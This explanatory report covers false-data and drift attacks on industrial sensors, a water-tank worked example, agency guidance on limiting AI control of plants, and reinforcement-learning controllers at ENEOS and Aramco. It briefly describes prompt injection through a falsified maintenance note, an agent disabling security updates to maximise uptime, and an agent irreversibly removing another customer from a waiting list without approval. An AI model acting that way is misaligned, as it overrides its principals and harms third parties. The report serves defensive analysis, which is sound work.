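If the size of the residual, ‖r‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the control centre concludes that some of the readings are bad.

Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some error c. The new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate is now wrong by c, but the residual is unchanged. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass as well, no matter how large c is.

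For example, if two equally accurate meters measure the same flow of 10 in a pipe, H is a column of two ones and the best estimate of the flow is the average of their readings.

| Added to the readings | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
| (2, 2) | 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 and 0 |
| (2, 0) | 12 and 10 | 11 | +1 and −1 |

Adding (2, 2) to the meter readings corresponds to c = 2 and makes the meters agree exactly on a wrong flow. Adding (2, 0) makes them disagree, with a residual of size √2, or about 1.4.

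Whether this disagreement raises an alarm depends on the threshold. Real meters always differ slightly, so a threshold of zero would cause constant false alarms. With a threshold of 1.5, the control centre would accept even the readings 12 and 10, and its estimate would be wrong by 1. The journal version of the paper (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) extends the analysis to attacks that exploit this tolerance.

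Protecting one meter from tampering rules out any perfectly hidden attack on this pipe. If the attacker cannot change the second meter's reading, the second entry of a must be 0, and because both entries equal c, the first must be 0 too. In a larger system, ruling out such attacks requires protected meters that can determine all of x by themselves.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, changing 10 of them was usually enough to give one chosen quantity a specific false value. But the attack is difficult in practice. The attacker has to know the current H, which changes whenever the operator takes a line out of service, and has to alter either meters in guarded substations or their data on the way to the control centre. The proof also relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids. Liu and colleagues acknowledge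 in the longer version that experienced operators might notice something odd.

The 2009 paper mentions breaking into the control centre as one way to obtain H. A data breach of this kind gives the attacker the information needed for the later manipulation.

### Replay and slow drift

The residual test compares readings taken at the same moment. An attacker can also replay earlier readings, as the older version of Stuxnet did with its 21-second recording. These readings are consistent with each other because they were accurate when recorded.

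However, a recording does not respond to changes in the process. If an operator raises the tank's setpoint from 3.0 to 3.2 metres during a replay, the level on the screen does not move. Engineers can test for a replay by making small, unpredictable changes to the process and checking that the measurements follow. A real sensor's random noise also does not repeat every 21 seconds, so comparing the readings with earlier data can expose a short loop.

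In a slow drift, the attacker adds a tiny error that grows over time. Each reading is close enough to the one before to look plausible and avoid setting off an alarm. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Invisible Manipulation*, using a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) with a large battery. No sensor measures the battery's charge directly, so software estimates it from voltage and current. Small errors in these two measurements can gradually push the estimate away from the true charge.

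In one scenario that Xiao and colleagues describe, the control centre receives false data showing that a microgrid's battery is 90% full at six in the evening and 45% full at midnight, as planned. The battery is actually 70% full at six and 20% full at midnight. The microgrid may then shut down during the night because its battery is nearly empty. Xiao and colleagues designed the false data to pass a range check, a residual test and a comparison between two separate estimates of the charge.

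An attacker who wants to stay hidden faces a trade-off between disrupting the process and avoiding detection. In *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, Ye and Tang (2025) measure how far an attack shifts the state of the process and the sensor readings from their usual patterns. The attacker wants a large shift in the process but a small one in the readings. A defender can use the same calculation to find which sensors an attacker could exploit most effectively, and protect those first.

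### The tank with a drifting level reading

Suppose the tank's level reading falls a further 1 centimetre below the true level every minute. To keep the reading at its setpoint of 3.0 metres, the controller has to let the true level rise by 1 centimetre a minute.

This takes very little extra water. One centimetre over 2 square metres is 20 litres, so the inflow exceeds the outflow by 20 litres a minute, or a third of a litre a second. After 150 minutes, the tank holds 3,000 litres more than at the start. The true level is 4.5 metres, but the screen still shows 3.0. (A controller that responds only to the present error would hold the reading at 2.97 metres and reach the same level about three minutes later.)

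Several common safeguards would not detect this attack. The reading stays constant, so it would not trigger an alarm for rapid changes, and a check on new commands would not help because the setpoint stays constant too. There is only one level sensor, so its reading cannot be compared with another.

Flow meters on the inlet and the outlet could reveal the drift. In one hour, 1,200 litres more flow in than out, although the level seems not to change. If each meter is accurate to within 1%, their errors explain at most about 720 litres of that. To remain hidden, the attacker would also have to falsify a flow meter by an amount that matches the false level.

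The independent switch stops the rise at 4.5 metres. Without it, the tank would overflow after 200 minutes. The switch also warns the operators, because it should never act when the level is 3.0 metres. Someone who sees that it has acted while the level sensor reads 3.0 metres knows that either the switch or the sensor is wrong.

A high-level switch protects only against overfilling. If the reported level drifts above the true level by 1 centimetre a minute, the controller empties the tank in 300 minutes. A second switch near the bottom could raise an alarm while there is still water for customers.

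Drift becomes more dangerous when the attacker combines it with a control action. After 75 minutes, the screen shows 3.0 metres and the true level is 3.75 metres. If the attacker then closes the outlet, the controller would still stop the inflow at a reading of about 4.0 metres. But because the reading is too low, the water reaches the switch first, in a little over four minutes, even though the inlet valve and controller work as designed. If the switch is also not working, the level rises to about 4.8 metres, close to the top of the tank.

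Neither the false data nor the control action would have caused the harm alone. The false data used up part of the safety margin without anyone noticing, so the control action only had to use up the rest. The timing of such an attack therefore depends on the process, and evidence from a single moment can look harmless.

### When a learned model acts on the reading

A fixed controller has no built-in defence against a false reading, so the problem existed before learned models. But a model can make the consequences larger and harder to predict.

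The 150-minute example needed only simple arithmetic because the ordinary controller is predictable. A learned model may combine the level with dozens of other measurements, and a false reading can produce a combination that did not occur in its training data. The model's proposed action is then hard to predict.

A model that chooses setpoints can also turn false data into a new command. After 130 minutes of drift, the tank's true level is 4.3 metres, but the historian records 3.0. The model expects high evening demand and proposes a routine setpoint of 3.2 metres. The controller raises the water level until the reading has risen by 20 centimetres, which brings the true level to 4.5 metres and triggers the switch 20 minutes earlier than the drift alone would have, or slightly less if the controller needs time to respond. The attacker never changed the setpoint directly. A rule that allows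 any setpoint between 2.5 and 3.5 metres would accept the proposal, and so would a more careful rule that compared it with the recorded level.

The risk grows with how far ahead the software plans. The tank's controller reacts only to the current error, so it starts to bring the level down once the readings are correct again. In the battery scenario, the energy-management program uses the false charge reading to plan many hours of operation. By the time somebody discovers the false reading, the battery has already delivered the energy that the microgrid needs for the night, and correcting the data does not recharge it.

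Ye and Tang write that data-driven control depends even more on data integrity than conventional feedback control does. False readings can also stay in the historian and enter the next round of training data, so the damage may outlast the attack.

A learned model can instead be used for defence. If it receives the tank's level and both flows, it could learn that they have to match and raise an alarm during the drift. Ye and Tang are cautious about neural networks in this role. They note that one such detector needs a large amount of labelled training data and may not recognise new kinds of attack, and that carefully chosen inputs can mislead neural networks. For the tank, simple arithmetic on the two flow meters' readings is enough and is easier to verify.

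### Limiting the damage by design

Because a careful attacker can evade detection, some engineers plan for detection to fail and try to limit the effect of false readings. In *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025) redesign the controller to do this without changing how the plant normally behaves.

The method works because the measurements of a process are related, so a controller can often calculate the same command from different combinations of sensors. The combinations give the same result as long as there are no disturbances and all readings are true. When one reading is false, the results differ, and some combinations pass less of the error on to the command than others.

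To choose among versions of the controller, Huisman and colleagues consider every false signal that would keep the residual below the alarm threshold. They calculate a boundary around all the states that these signals, combined with normal disturbances, could push the plant into. The best version is the one with the smallest boundary. They assume the attacker knows everything about the plant, the controller and the detector.

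They tried the method on a model of four connected water tanks with two pumps. The original controller used only the levels of the two lower tanks. The measure of the boundary's size adds up squared distances, so smaller values are better:

| Sensors under attack | Original controller | Redesigned controller | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tank 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 | 11% |
| Upper tank 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1% |
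| Lower tank 2 and upper tank 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 | 15% |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 | 16% |

The gains are modest. The measure uses squared distances, so a 16% reduction in it shortens the distances themselves by only about 8%. In a simulated attack on tank 1's sensor, the new controller kept tanks 1 and 4 closer to their proper levels, but tanks 2 and 3 did worse than before.

The comparison between sensors may be more useful to a plant than the redesigned controller, because a company that can afford to protect only some of its sensors could use it to decide which to protect first. False readings of the lower tanks' levels can do great damage, but a false reading for upper tank 4 hardly matters because the original controller does not use it.

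Many plants also do not meet the method's conditions. The four-tank controller needed a level sensor in every tank, and the single tank with one level sensor has no alternative combination. The calculation assumes that the attacker can change only measurements and that the connection from the controller to the pumps is secure. The method therefore does not protect against attacks like those in Ukraine and Poland, where the attackers operated the equipment directly.

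Physical limits are cruder but do not depend on where the attacker gets in. If the tank had an overflow pipe at 4.8 metres that could carry the inlet's full flow, the water could not reach the rim. This would hold whether the cause was a false reading, a harmful setpoint, a disabled switch or a mistake by the learned model.

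## The case for keeping learned models out of the control path

Advocates of keeping learned models out of the control path would let a model read plant data and advise operators, but leave control to conventional controllers and people. A model with no connection for sending commands cannot send a harmful one. An intruder who takes over its server cannot use it to open a valve, and a mistake in its output affects the plant only if a person acts on it.

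On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, issued guidance that contains much of the case for keeping learned models out of the control path. The agencies do not fully adopt this position, but most of their recommendations support it.

### What the agencies recommend

The guidance has four principles. Companies should understand AI, including its particular risks and the training their staff will need. They should consider whether AI suits the task at all, and how it would affect their data, suppliers and existing equipment. They should establish governance, with clear responsibilities, regular audits, and tests on separate equipment before a model runs in the live plant. They should also build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can supervise the model and the plant can keep running without it.

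CISA and its partners write that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also advise companies to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays.

"Safety" in the guidance always means physical safety. Whether to shut the tank's inlet at 4.5 metres is a safety decision, so an LLM should not make it. Raising the setpoint from 3.0 to 3.2 metres before the evening peak is ordinary control. The sentence about LLMs does not clearly cover that change, but the advice to limit active control does, and it applies to every kind of AI.

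But the agencies advise limiting closed-loop use, not forbidding it. They even suggest safeguards where AI already updates control logic, such as setting safety thresholds or comparing its results with readings from other sensors, so that a person can step in. The guidance is also voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, does not "impose requirements" or "mandate actions".

Some press accounts make the agencies' guidance sound stricter than it is. The guidance contains no binding prohibitions, although the headline of Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* suggests that it does. The agencies call it essential to follow the guidance's principles but leave the decision to operators, while SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* describes them as principles operators "must follow". The guidance also advises operators to demand that AI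 vendors disclose their software components and where they keep data, which Secure IoT Office's *CISA and Five Allies Tell You Not to Put LLMs in Safety-Critical* (2026) reports as a requirement on the vendors themselves.

The table of ten risks in CISA's AI security guidance for critical infrastructure lists consequences such as unsafe conditions, damaged equipment and halted production, but not data breaches. Robb (2026), in *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*, nevertheless wrote that CISA was especially concerned about data breaches and other threats, and the guidance does discuss how to protect plant data.

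### The risks behind the advice

Manipulation is the first entry in that table. An attacker can tamper with a model, its data or the software around it. LLMs are also open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads as data. For example, an attacker could falsely write in a maintenance note that the tank's high-level switch now acts at 5.5 metres. If the LLM only advises, the attacker still has to get a bad recommendation past an operator, but if it can write setpoints, the attacker in effect can too.

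Models can also become less accurate without any attack, when new data differs from the data used for training. CISA calls this drift. If a new housing estate moves the evening peak from seven o'clock to six, the model may keep filling the tank for a seven o'clock peak. The agencies recommend monitoring the model's results and returning the plant to a system without AI if they fall below a set threshold.

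When a model goes wrong, engineers may struggle to find out why, which delays the repair. They can read the rule in the tank's ordinary controller and see immediately why the valve opened, but they have no comparable way to see why a neural network proposed 3.8 metres. Researchers are working on tools that explain a model's decisions, but the agencies consider it an open question whether these tools would be adequate for OT.

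False alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. Operators who rely on a model can also miss problems that it fails to detect, and lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Keeping the model out of the control path removes neither risk, because an advisory model can also raise false alarms and make operators complacent. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check the model's output against other evidence, including their own senses, which at the tank could mean going to look at the water.

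The last risk is unreliability. According to CISA, AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own in industrial settings, and it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. The agencies are particularly cautious about active systems because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". With the outlet closed and the inlet valve stuck open, the tank's operator has five minutes before the water reaches the switch. If the model only displays recommendations on a screen, a bad one cannot begin those five minutes until someone enters it.

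### A generator with 30 days' warning

CISA and its partners use their fictional generator case to show how a company might decide whether to use AI. The company wants the 30 days' warning because breakdowns and maintenance cost it too much. The model needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and must process large amounts of data in near-real time.

The company sets its conditions in advance. It protects the collected data in transit and in storage, and logs any access or change. Collecting the data must not push network use above 80% of capacity, presumably to leave room for other traffic. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must include enough context for staff to act on it. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15%, and overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how productively equipment runs, rises by 10%.

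The condition on false alarms is harder to meet than it looks. The agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a company has 100 generators, each of which fails once in five years, and the model assesses every generator once a month. That makes 1,200 assessments a year, of which about 20 come shortly before a failure. If the model recognises 90% of the coming failures and wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of the other assessments, the results for a year are:

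| | Assessments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is coming | 20 | 18 |
| No failure is coming | 1,180 | 59 |
| Total | 1,200 | 77 |

Only 18 of the 77 alarms, or 23%, are genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to about 60%. A system that automatically shut down a generator at every alarm would cause 59 unnecessary shutdowns a year, whereas a technician can inspect the machine first.

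For a predictive maintenance system, the agencies recommend read-only access to plant data. They also recommend that the company log the model's inputs and outputs with their times, show its performance on the operators' usual screens, regularly test it for weaknesses, and use a statistical check to flag unusual recommendations. For instance, if the recommended downtime averages 20 hours with a standard deviation of 4, the check might flag anything above 32 hours. This would catch a sudden jump but miss a model that had always been wrong by the same amount.

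Separation suits the generator. With 30 days' warning, it hardly matters if the data reaches the model an hour late or a technician takes a day to respond, and the model does not need to write to the plant. Separation has much greater drawbacks for a model that must respond within minutes.

### Sending data out without letting commands in

CISA and its partners prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends out the data a model needs and the model has no permanent access to the plant network. When data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through an intermediate store that the company audits.

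*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from the same seven countries, gives more technical detail. In its design, the historian inside the plant sends its data one way to a second historian in a buffer network. Office systems query this copy and never contact the plant directly. The tank's model could forecast demand from the copy, and an intruder who took over the model would reach the copied readings but not the tank's controller.

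They also recommend that every connection start from inside the plant, so that the firewall does not need to accept connections from outside and attackers have fewer ways in. This has become more urgent because attackers now use LLM-driven tools to try more routes against more organisations, according to CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The alert's first recommendation is to reduce the number of internet-facing systems.

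A connection opened from inside the plant can still bring data in, just as a web browser opens a connection and receives the website's content through it. Software at the tank could contact the model every five minutes, fetch a new setpoint and write it to the controller. The model would then be in closed-loop use even if the firewall accepted no connections from outside.

One-way transfer closes this return path. The strongest version uses a data diode, whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, so nobody can reverse the flow by changing a setting. The NCSC recommends one-way traffic where possible and suggests considering hardware such as diodes where the threat or risk is high. A diode can also keep sending readings out while the company isolates the rest of the site during an attack.

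A data diode controls the direction of data but doesn't check its content. If a tank's level reading is false, the diode sends the false reading to the model. NCSC warns against installing one diode in each direction and letting software manage the exchange. Such a pair restores two-way communication, and the software on the plant's side has to process whatever arrives from outside.

The same guidance is firmer on control than the December text. NCSC advises companies to ensure that monitoring, analytics and business systems have no direct control over OT equipment. This would rule out closed-loop use of any model that counts as an analytics system, although NCSC describes its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements.

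### How strict the separation should be

Keeping OT separate from other networks is older advice that applies with or without AI. It is one of six general principles of OT security in *Joint Guidance* from New Zealand's NCSC. Some engineers want to enforce the separation with hardware. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* describes the UK-led recommendations as a "push-only" design and calls one-way hardware a powerful way to enforce that design. This reading is somewhat stricter than the recommendations themselves, which also allow outside suppliers to connect through a monitored intermediary.

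In *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, Ginter welcomes the UK-led guidance's coverage of one-way hardware and its advice on "abstracting" any instructions that OT receives from business networks or the internet. For the tank, this could mean that a cloud service may send only "expect high demand tonight" and conventional software in the plant chooses the level. An intruder in the cloud service could send the message at the wrong time, but could not request a level of 4.8 metres.

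Remote mines show why some companies want a return path. In *Abstraction for Safe Closed-Loop Control by Cloud Systems in Mining*, Ginter accepts that central cloud services have substantial benefits for sites far from population centres, but warns that an attacker who compromises one could send malicious instructions to the mine. Ginter writes for Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways and so has a commercial interest in strict separation. Even so, abstraction allows some closed-loop control.

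Separation cannot be the only defence either. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with other US departments, states that defences at the edge of the network are no longer sufficient and recommends planning as if an intruder were already inside. Such an intruder could reach the tank's controller without touching the model, so the controller still needs its own protection even if the connection to the model is one-way.

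### Approval, logs and a way back

CISA and its partners expect three benefits from involving people in a model's decisions. The plant becomes safer, because an operator can supply context that the model lacks, for example that a crew is about to work on the tank's outlet. It becomes more reliable, because operators can detect and correct the model's errors and stay in practice for emergencies. The company also trusts the system more. Only evidence from experiments and real plants can show whether operators can recognise a bad recommendation in time.

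The agencies also recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Suppose the model uses an operator's account, and the tank's setpoint changes to 3.8 metres at 18:05. The log shows only the operator's name, so investigators cannot tell whether the operator, the model or an intruder made the change. If the model has its own identity, they can tell which account to examine, but they still cannot be sure that the model acted on its own, because an attacker may have taken over the model or its account.

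There should also be a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. For the tank, the company could have the setpoint go back to 3.0 metres if the model sends nothing for ten minutes or its forecasts become too inaccurate. This is easy with an advisory model, because the ordinary controller is already running the tank and the operator loses only the advice.

Manual control is a much weaker fallback than conventional controllers. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The figure covers the loss of automation in general, not the loss of a learned model, but it suggests that a company adding a model should keep its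 conventional controllers working rather than rely on staff to replace both.

### What separation costs

The main objection to separation is that it gives up much of what a model could do. The tank's model makes a proposal every five minutes, or 288 a day. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check and enter each one, a single tank takes almost two and a half hours a day. The company would probably ask for fewer proposals, and the model would then follow demand less closely. In faster processes, a person could not approve each change.

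The agencies say a company should first establish whether it needs the model. CISA advises comparing AI with other technologies on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, and checking whether an established one would do. NCSC wants a formal business case before a company makes any new OT connection. The case should state why the company needs the connection, what it gains, how much risk it accepts, what an attacker could do with the connection, what new dependencies arise, and which senior person is responsible.

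The tank's model would probably fail this test. Raising the level by 20 centimetres before the evening peak stores an extra 400 litres, which lasts 40 seconds at ten litres a second. A timer that raises the setpoint every afternoon would achieve about the same without connecting a model to the controls.

This answer does not settle the matter for plants where frequent disturbances make a fixed operating point expensive. There, the business case may favour a model that adjusts setpoints continuously. The December guidance advises limits and caution in such cases but does not specify how large the benefit must be to justify closed-loop use, so each company has to decide that for itself.

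Brockway (2026), who works for a security consultancy, raises a different objection in *We've Seen This Movie*, about organisation more than networks. Brockway describes a maintenance team that loads a stamping press's manuals and fault history into a small model beside the PLC. Downtime falls, but the company's security staff do not know that the model exists, what data it uses or what it may recommend. If the OT department manages its AI separately, security staff can easily overlook such models.

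Brockway would set one AI policy for the whole company and let OT staff decide how to apply it to their own equipment. A company could do this and still keep models out of the control path, and Brockway points out that the December guidance recommends that IT and OT specialists work together. CISA also recommends an inventory of all AI components in OT, which would have revealed the model at the press.

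### Later advice on AI agents

In May 2026, agencies from five of the seven countries published further advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It deals mainly with LLM agents and is more restrictive than the December guidance. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access, especially to critical systems. It also says that a person should approve any high-impact action, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

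The agencies worry that an agent may fulfil its task in a way nobody intended. In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. Similarly, an agent told to keep a pump running in a plant could raise the temperature limit at which the pump stops.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a real case in which an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The agency repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The incident did not involve industrial equipment, but an agent controlling such equipment could also take actions it cannot undo, such as releasing water from a tank.

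The May advice covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December text for governance in OT. Applying it to a plant is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, since mistakes there usually have more serious consequences. The agencies do not rule out giving agents more authority in future. They suggest increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, and the US National Security Agency also recommends gradual deployment in its announcement (NSA, 2026).

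By October, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the NSA had also listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

### Claims that rest on the models of 2025

The December guidance gives no test results for its statement that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions. It is a judgement about the models available in 2025, and models have become much more capable since then. The Australian Signals Directorate still wrote in May 2026 that LLMs "quite often make mistakes", also without figures. A company would learn more by testing a current model on its own process. The other arguments depend less on how capable the model is:

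| Argument for separation | Would a more capable model weaken it? |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations and wrong decisions | Yes, if tests on the process confirm the improvement |
| False alarms | Partly; when failures are rare, even a low error rate produces many false alarms |
| Drift | Partly; the model still needs data that reflects changes in the plant |
| Poor explainability | Not necessarily; a better decision can be just as hard to explain |
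| False sensor readings | Only if other data reveals the error |
| Loss of operators' skills | No; operators may get less practice if the model rarely fails |
| An intruder using the model's write access | No; the intruder can send commands without the model |

The argument about write access holds even if the argument about reliability no longer applies. Even if an LLM never made a mistake, an attacker could use a stolen password to log in to its server and send the tank's controller a setpoint of 4.8 metres, which the controller would accept.

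## The case for letting models write setpoints within fixed limits

Supporters of closed-loop use accept that write access is a risk, but they argue that keeping models out of the control path also has drawbacks, because conventional controllers handle some processes badly and people have to compensate around the clock. They would let a model write setpoints, or even valve positions, as long as fixed rules limit what it can write and the plant's existing protection works without it. They can then accept that the model may fail, because it is never the only safeguard.

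### A tower that needed attention every 15 minutes

The best-documented example is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials produces butadiene for synthetic rubber. A distillation tower separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points, and product quality can suffer if the liquid level in the tower fluctuates. The tower runs partly on waste heat and partly on steam. The operators wanted to keep the level steady and the product pure while using as little steam as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

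Staff had tried to automate the two valves with the plant's DCS and with advanced process control, a predictive supervisory controller, but neither worked. Rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly and upset the tower. According to Yokogawa (2022), the control-system maker that supplied the learned controller, PID control copes poorly with several disturbances at once, and advanced process control copes poorly with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the raw material.

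Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the team had looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions, had useful data and offered a worthwhile gain. The team did not try to replace controllers that already worked. The water tank would not meet these criteria, because its PID controller only has to hold one level with one valve.

The model at Yokkaichi took over the operators' task, so it writes valve positions rather than setpoints. This gives it more direct control than the tank's model, which can move its valve only through an ordinary controller.

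### From the simulator to the valves

Japan's industry ministry subsidised the project, which began in August 2020, when the chemical company JSR still owned the plant. Engineers built a simulator of the tower and trained the model on it, so the model's early mistakes did no damage.

They then reviewed what the model had learned, using past operating data to check how it would have acted when problems occurred and live data to check whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions. If they could not easily explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.

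For the next six months, the model proposed valve settings, and the operators entered the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand. Sakura said that this long advisory period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

The company closed the loop only after that. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Rule-based limits restricted the model's output, and the existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active. Operators could switch the model off at any time, and the companies had planned what to do if it malfunctioned.

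In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that nervous operators phoned several times at first to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Such moves may account for some of the savings, but they also make it harder for an operator to tell a clever action from a fault.

### How FKDPP learns

The learning algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it in 2018 and first applied it to a model of a vinyl acetate plant. In 2019 they tested it on a training rig with three connected water tanks, and in 2020 on a simulation of an entire plant.

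Like other reinforcement-learning programs, FKDPP learns by trial and error from a score, called the reward. For the tower, the reward could rise when the level is steady and the product pure, and fall when the tower uses more steam. The program estimates the total future reward for each possible move:

Q = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

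The three parts of the algorithm's name describe how it keeps this manageable:

- **Factorial:** the policy has a separate part for each valve. If every valve has five possible moves, ten valves have almost ten million combinations, but only 50 individual moves.
- **Kernel:** a kernel is a function that measures how similar two states are. What the program learns at a level of 52% also informs its estimate for 53%, so it needs fewer trials.
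- **Dynamic policy programming:** the policy changes gradually. The new probability of a move is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(ηQ), where η sets the size of the step. Suppose two moves are equally likely and one is worth a point more. With η = 0.5, its probability rises from 50% to about 62%, not straight to 100%, so a few misleading trials cannot overturn the policy.

Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, quoted by Yokogawa (2023), calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning and recommends building knowledge of process control into it. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) explains that reinforcement-learning controllers need little computing power after training, because most of the computation is already done.

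However, penalizing a policy for crossing a safety limit does not guarantee that it will stay within the limit. For example, a policy for the tank might lose 100 points whenever the water reaches the switch at 4.5 metres, but gain one point an hour by running close to it. If the water reaches the switch once every 200 hours, the policy still gains a net 100 points over that period. A larger penalty could outweigh the gain, but the policy would still learn nothing about situations that the simulator never produces. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. This is a good reason to put the limits in separate software, as ENEOS did.

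### Thirty-five days, then four years

The model ran the tower for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator had to take over, and all of the product met its specification. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

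The companies report that the tower used about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa specifies that the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not with the whole plant's consumption. The figure also does not show that the model beats the best possible conventional controller, because nobody has published a side-by-side test.

It is also unclear how much of the saving required closed-loop use. Operators entered the model's proposals by hand for six months, but the companies have not published the steam consumption for that period. At 30 seconds for each of 96 daily rounds, manual entry takes 48 minutes a day, which is tedious but possible. The clearest benefit of closing the loop is that nobody has to do this work day and night, which Yokogawa says reduced stress and prevented input errors.

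All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference. The production team said the model's reliability "is 100%", which is best read as an expression of satisfaction with the product rather than a measured failure rate.

Four years without a failure is good evidence about routine operation but much weaker evidence about rare events. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, this record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 0.75 failures a year, or one every 16 months. The record also covers more than one model. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, but it later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022.

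A more useful figure would be how often the tower's alarms and interlocks activated before and after the change. An increase would mean a higher risk of accidents, as in the tank example. The companies have not published this figure.

The off switch also has a limitation. The production team said they could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation, but operators would then have to adjust these two valves by hand. Operators who have rarely done this for four years may have lost some skill, although the team also said that people can learn new techniques by watching the model. In the tank, by contrast, a conventional controller takes over when the model stops.

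### Several agents at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Several coordinated FKDPP agents control the unit that removes acid gases (hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide) from natural gas. A liquid containing amines absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Too little amine or steam leaves impurities in the natural gas, and too much is wasteful.

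The approach resembled the one at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. The companies introduced the agents in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the agents controlled its core process.

| | ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Aramco, Fadhili |
|---|---|---|
| What the model controls | Two valves on a distillation tower | Core process of an acid gas removal unit |
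| Reported savings | About 40% of steam | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of electricity |
| Compared with | Steam previously used to maintain the level | Not specified |
| Status of the figures | Year-long field test | Initial results, detailed evaluation still under way in October 2025 |
| Reported by | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials | Yokogawa and Aramco |

Fadhili shows that the method is not limited to one tower, and Yokogawa also reports a more stable process and much less manual intervention. But the announcement gives no figures for gas purity, so it is unclear whether the savings came from accepting lower quality.

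### Other products and the absence of LLMs

Closed-loop control of this kind is becoming a standard product. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a new version of its CENTUM control system that supports "AI control", according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the learned policy runs as a block inside the field controller, where operators monitor it like a PID loop. These details need confirmation because AI writes Le Fil IA's articles and no human reviews them before publication.

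Other companies are at an earlier stage. The chemical manufacturer Evonik and Siemens plan to start new functions in observing or advisory modes, then move to closed-loop actions "within defined safety boundaries" (Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*). RLCore, which sells reinforcement learning for water plants, launched a product in June 2026 that keeps learning while it works alongside existing controls (Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*). Continual learning could help a model adapt to changes in a plant, but it weakens the case for a staged deployment because the policy in use is no longer exactly the one that engineers reviewed.

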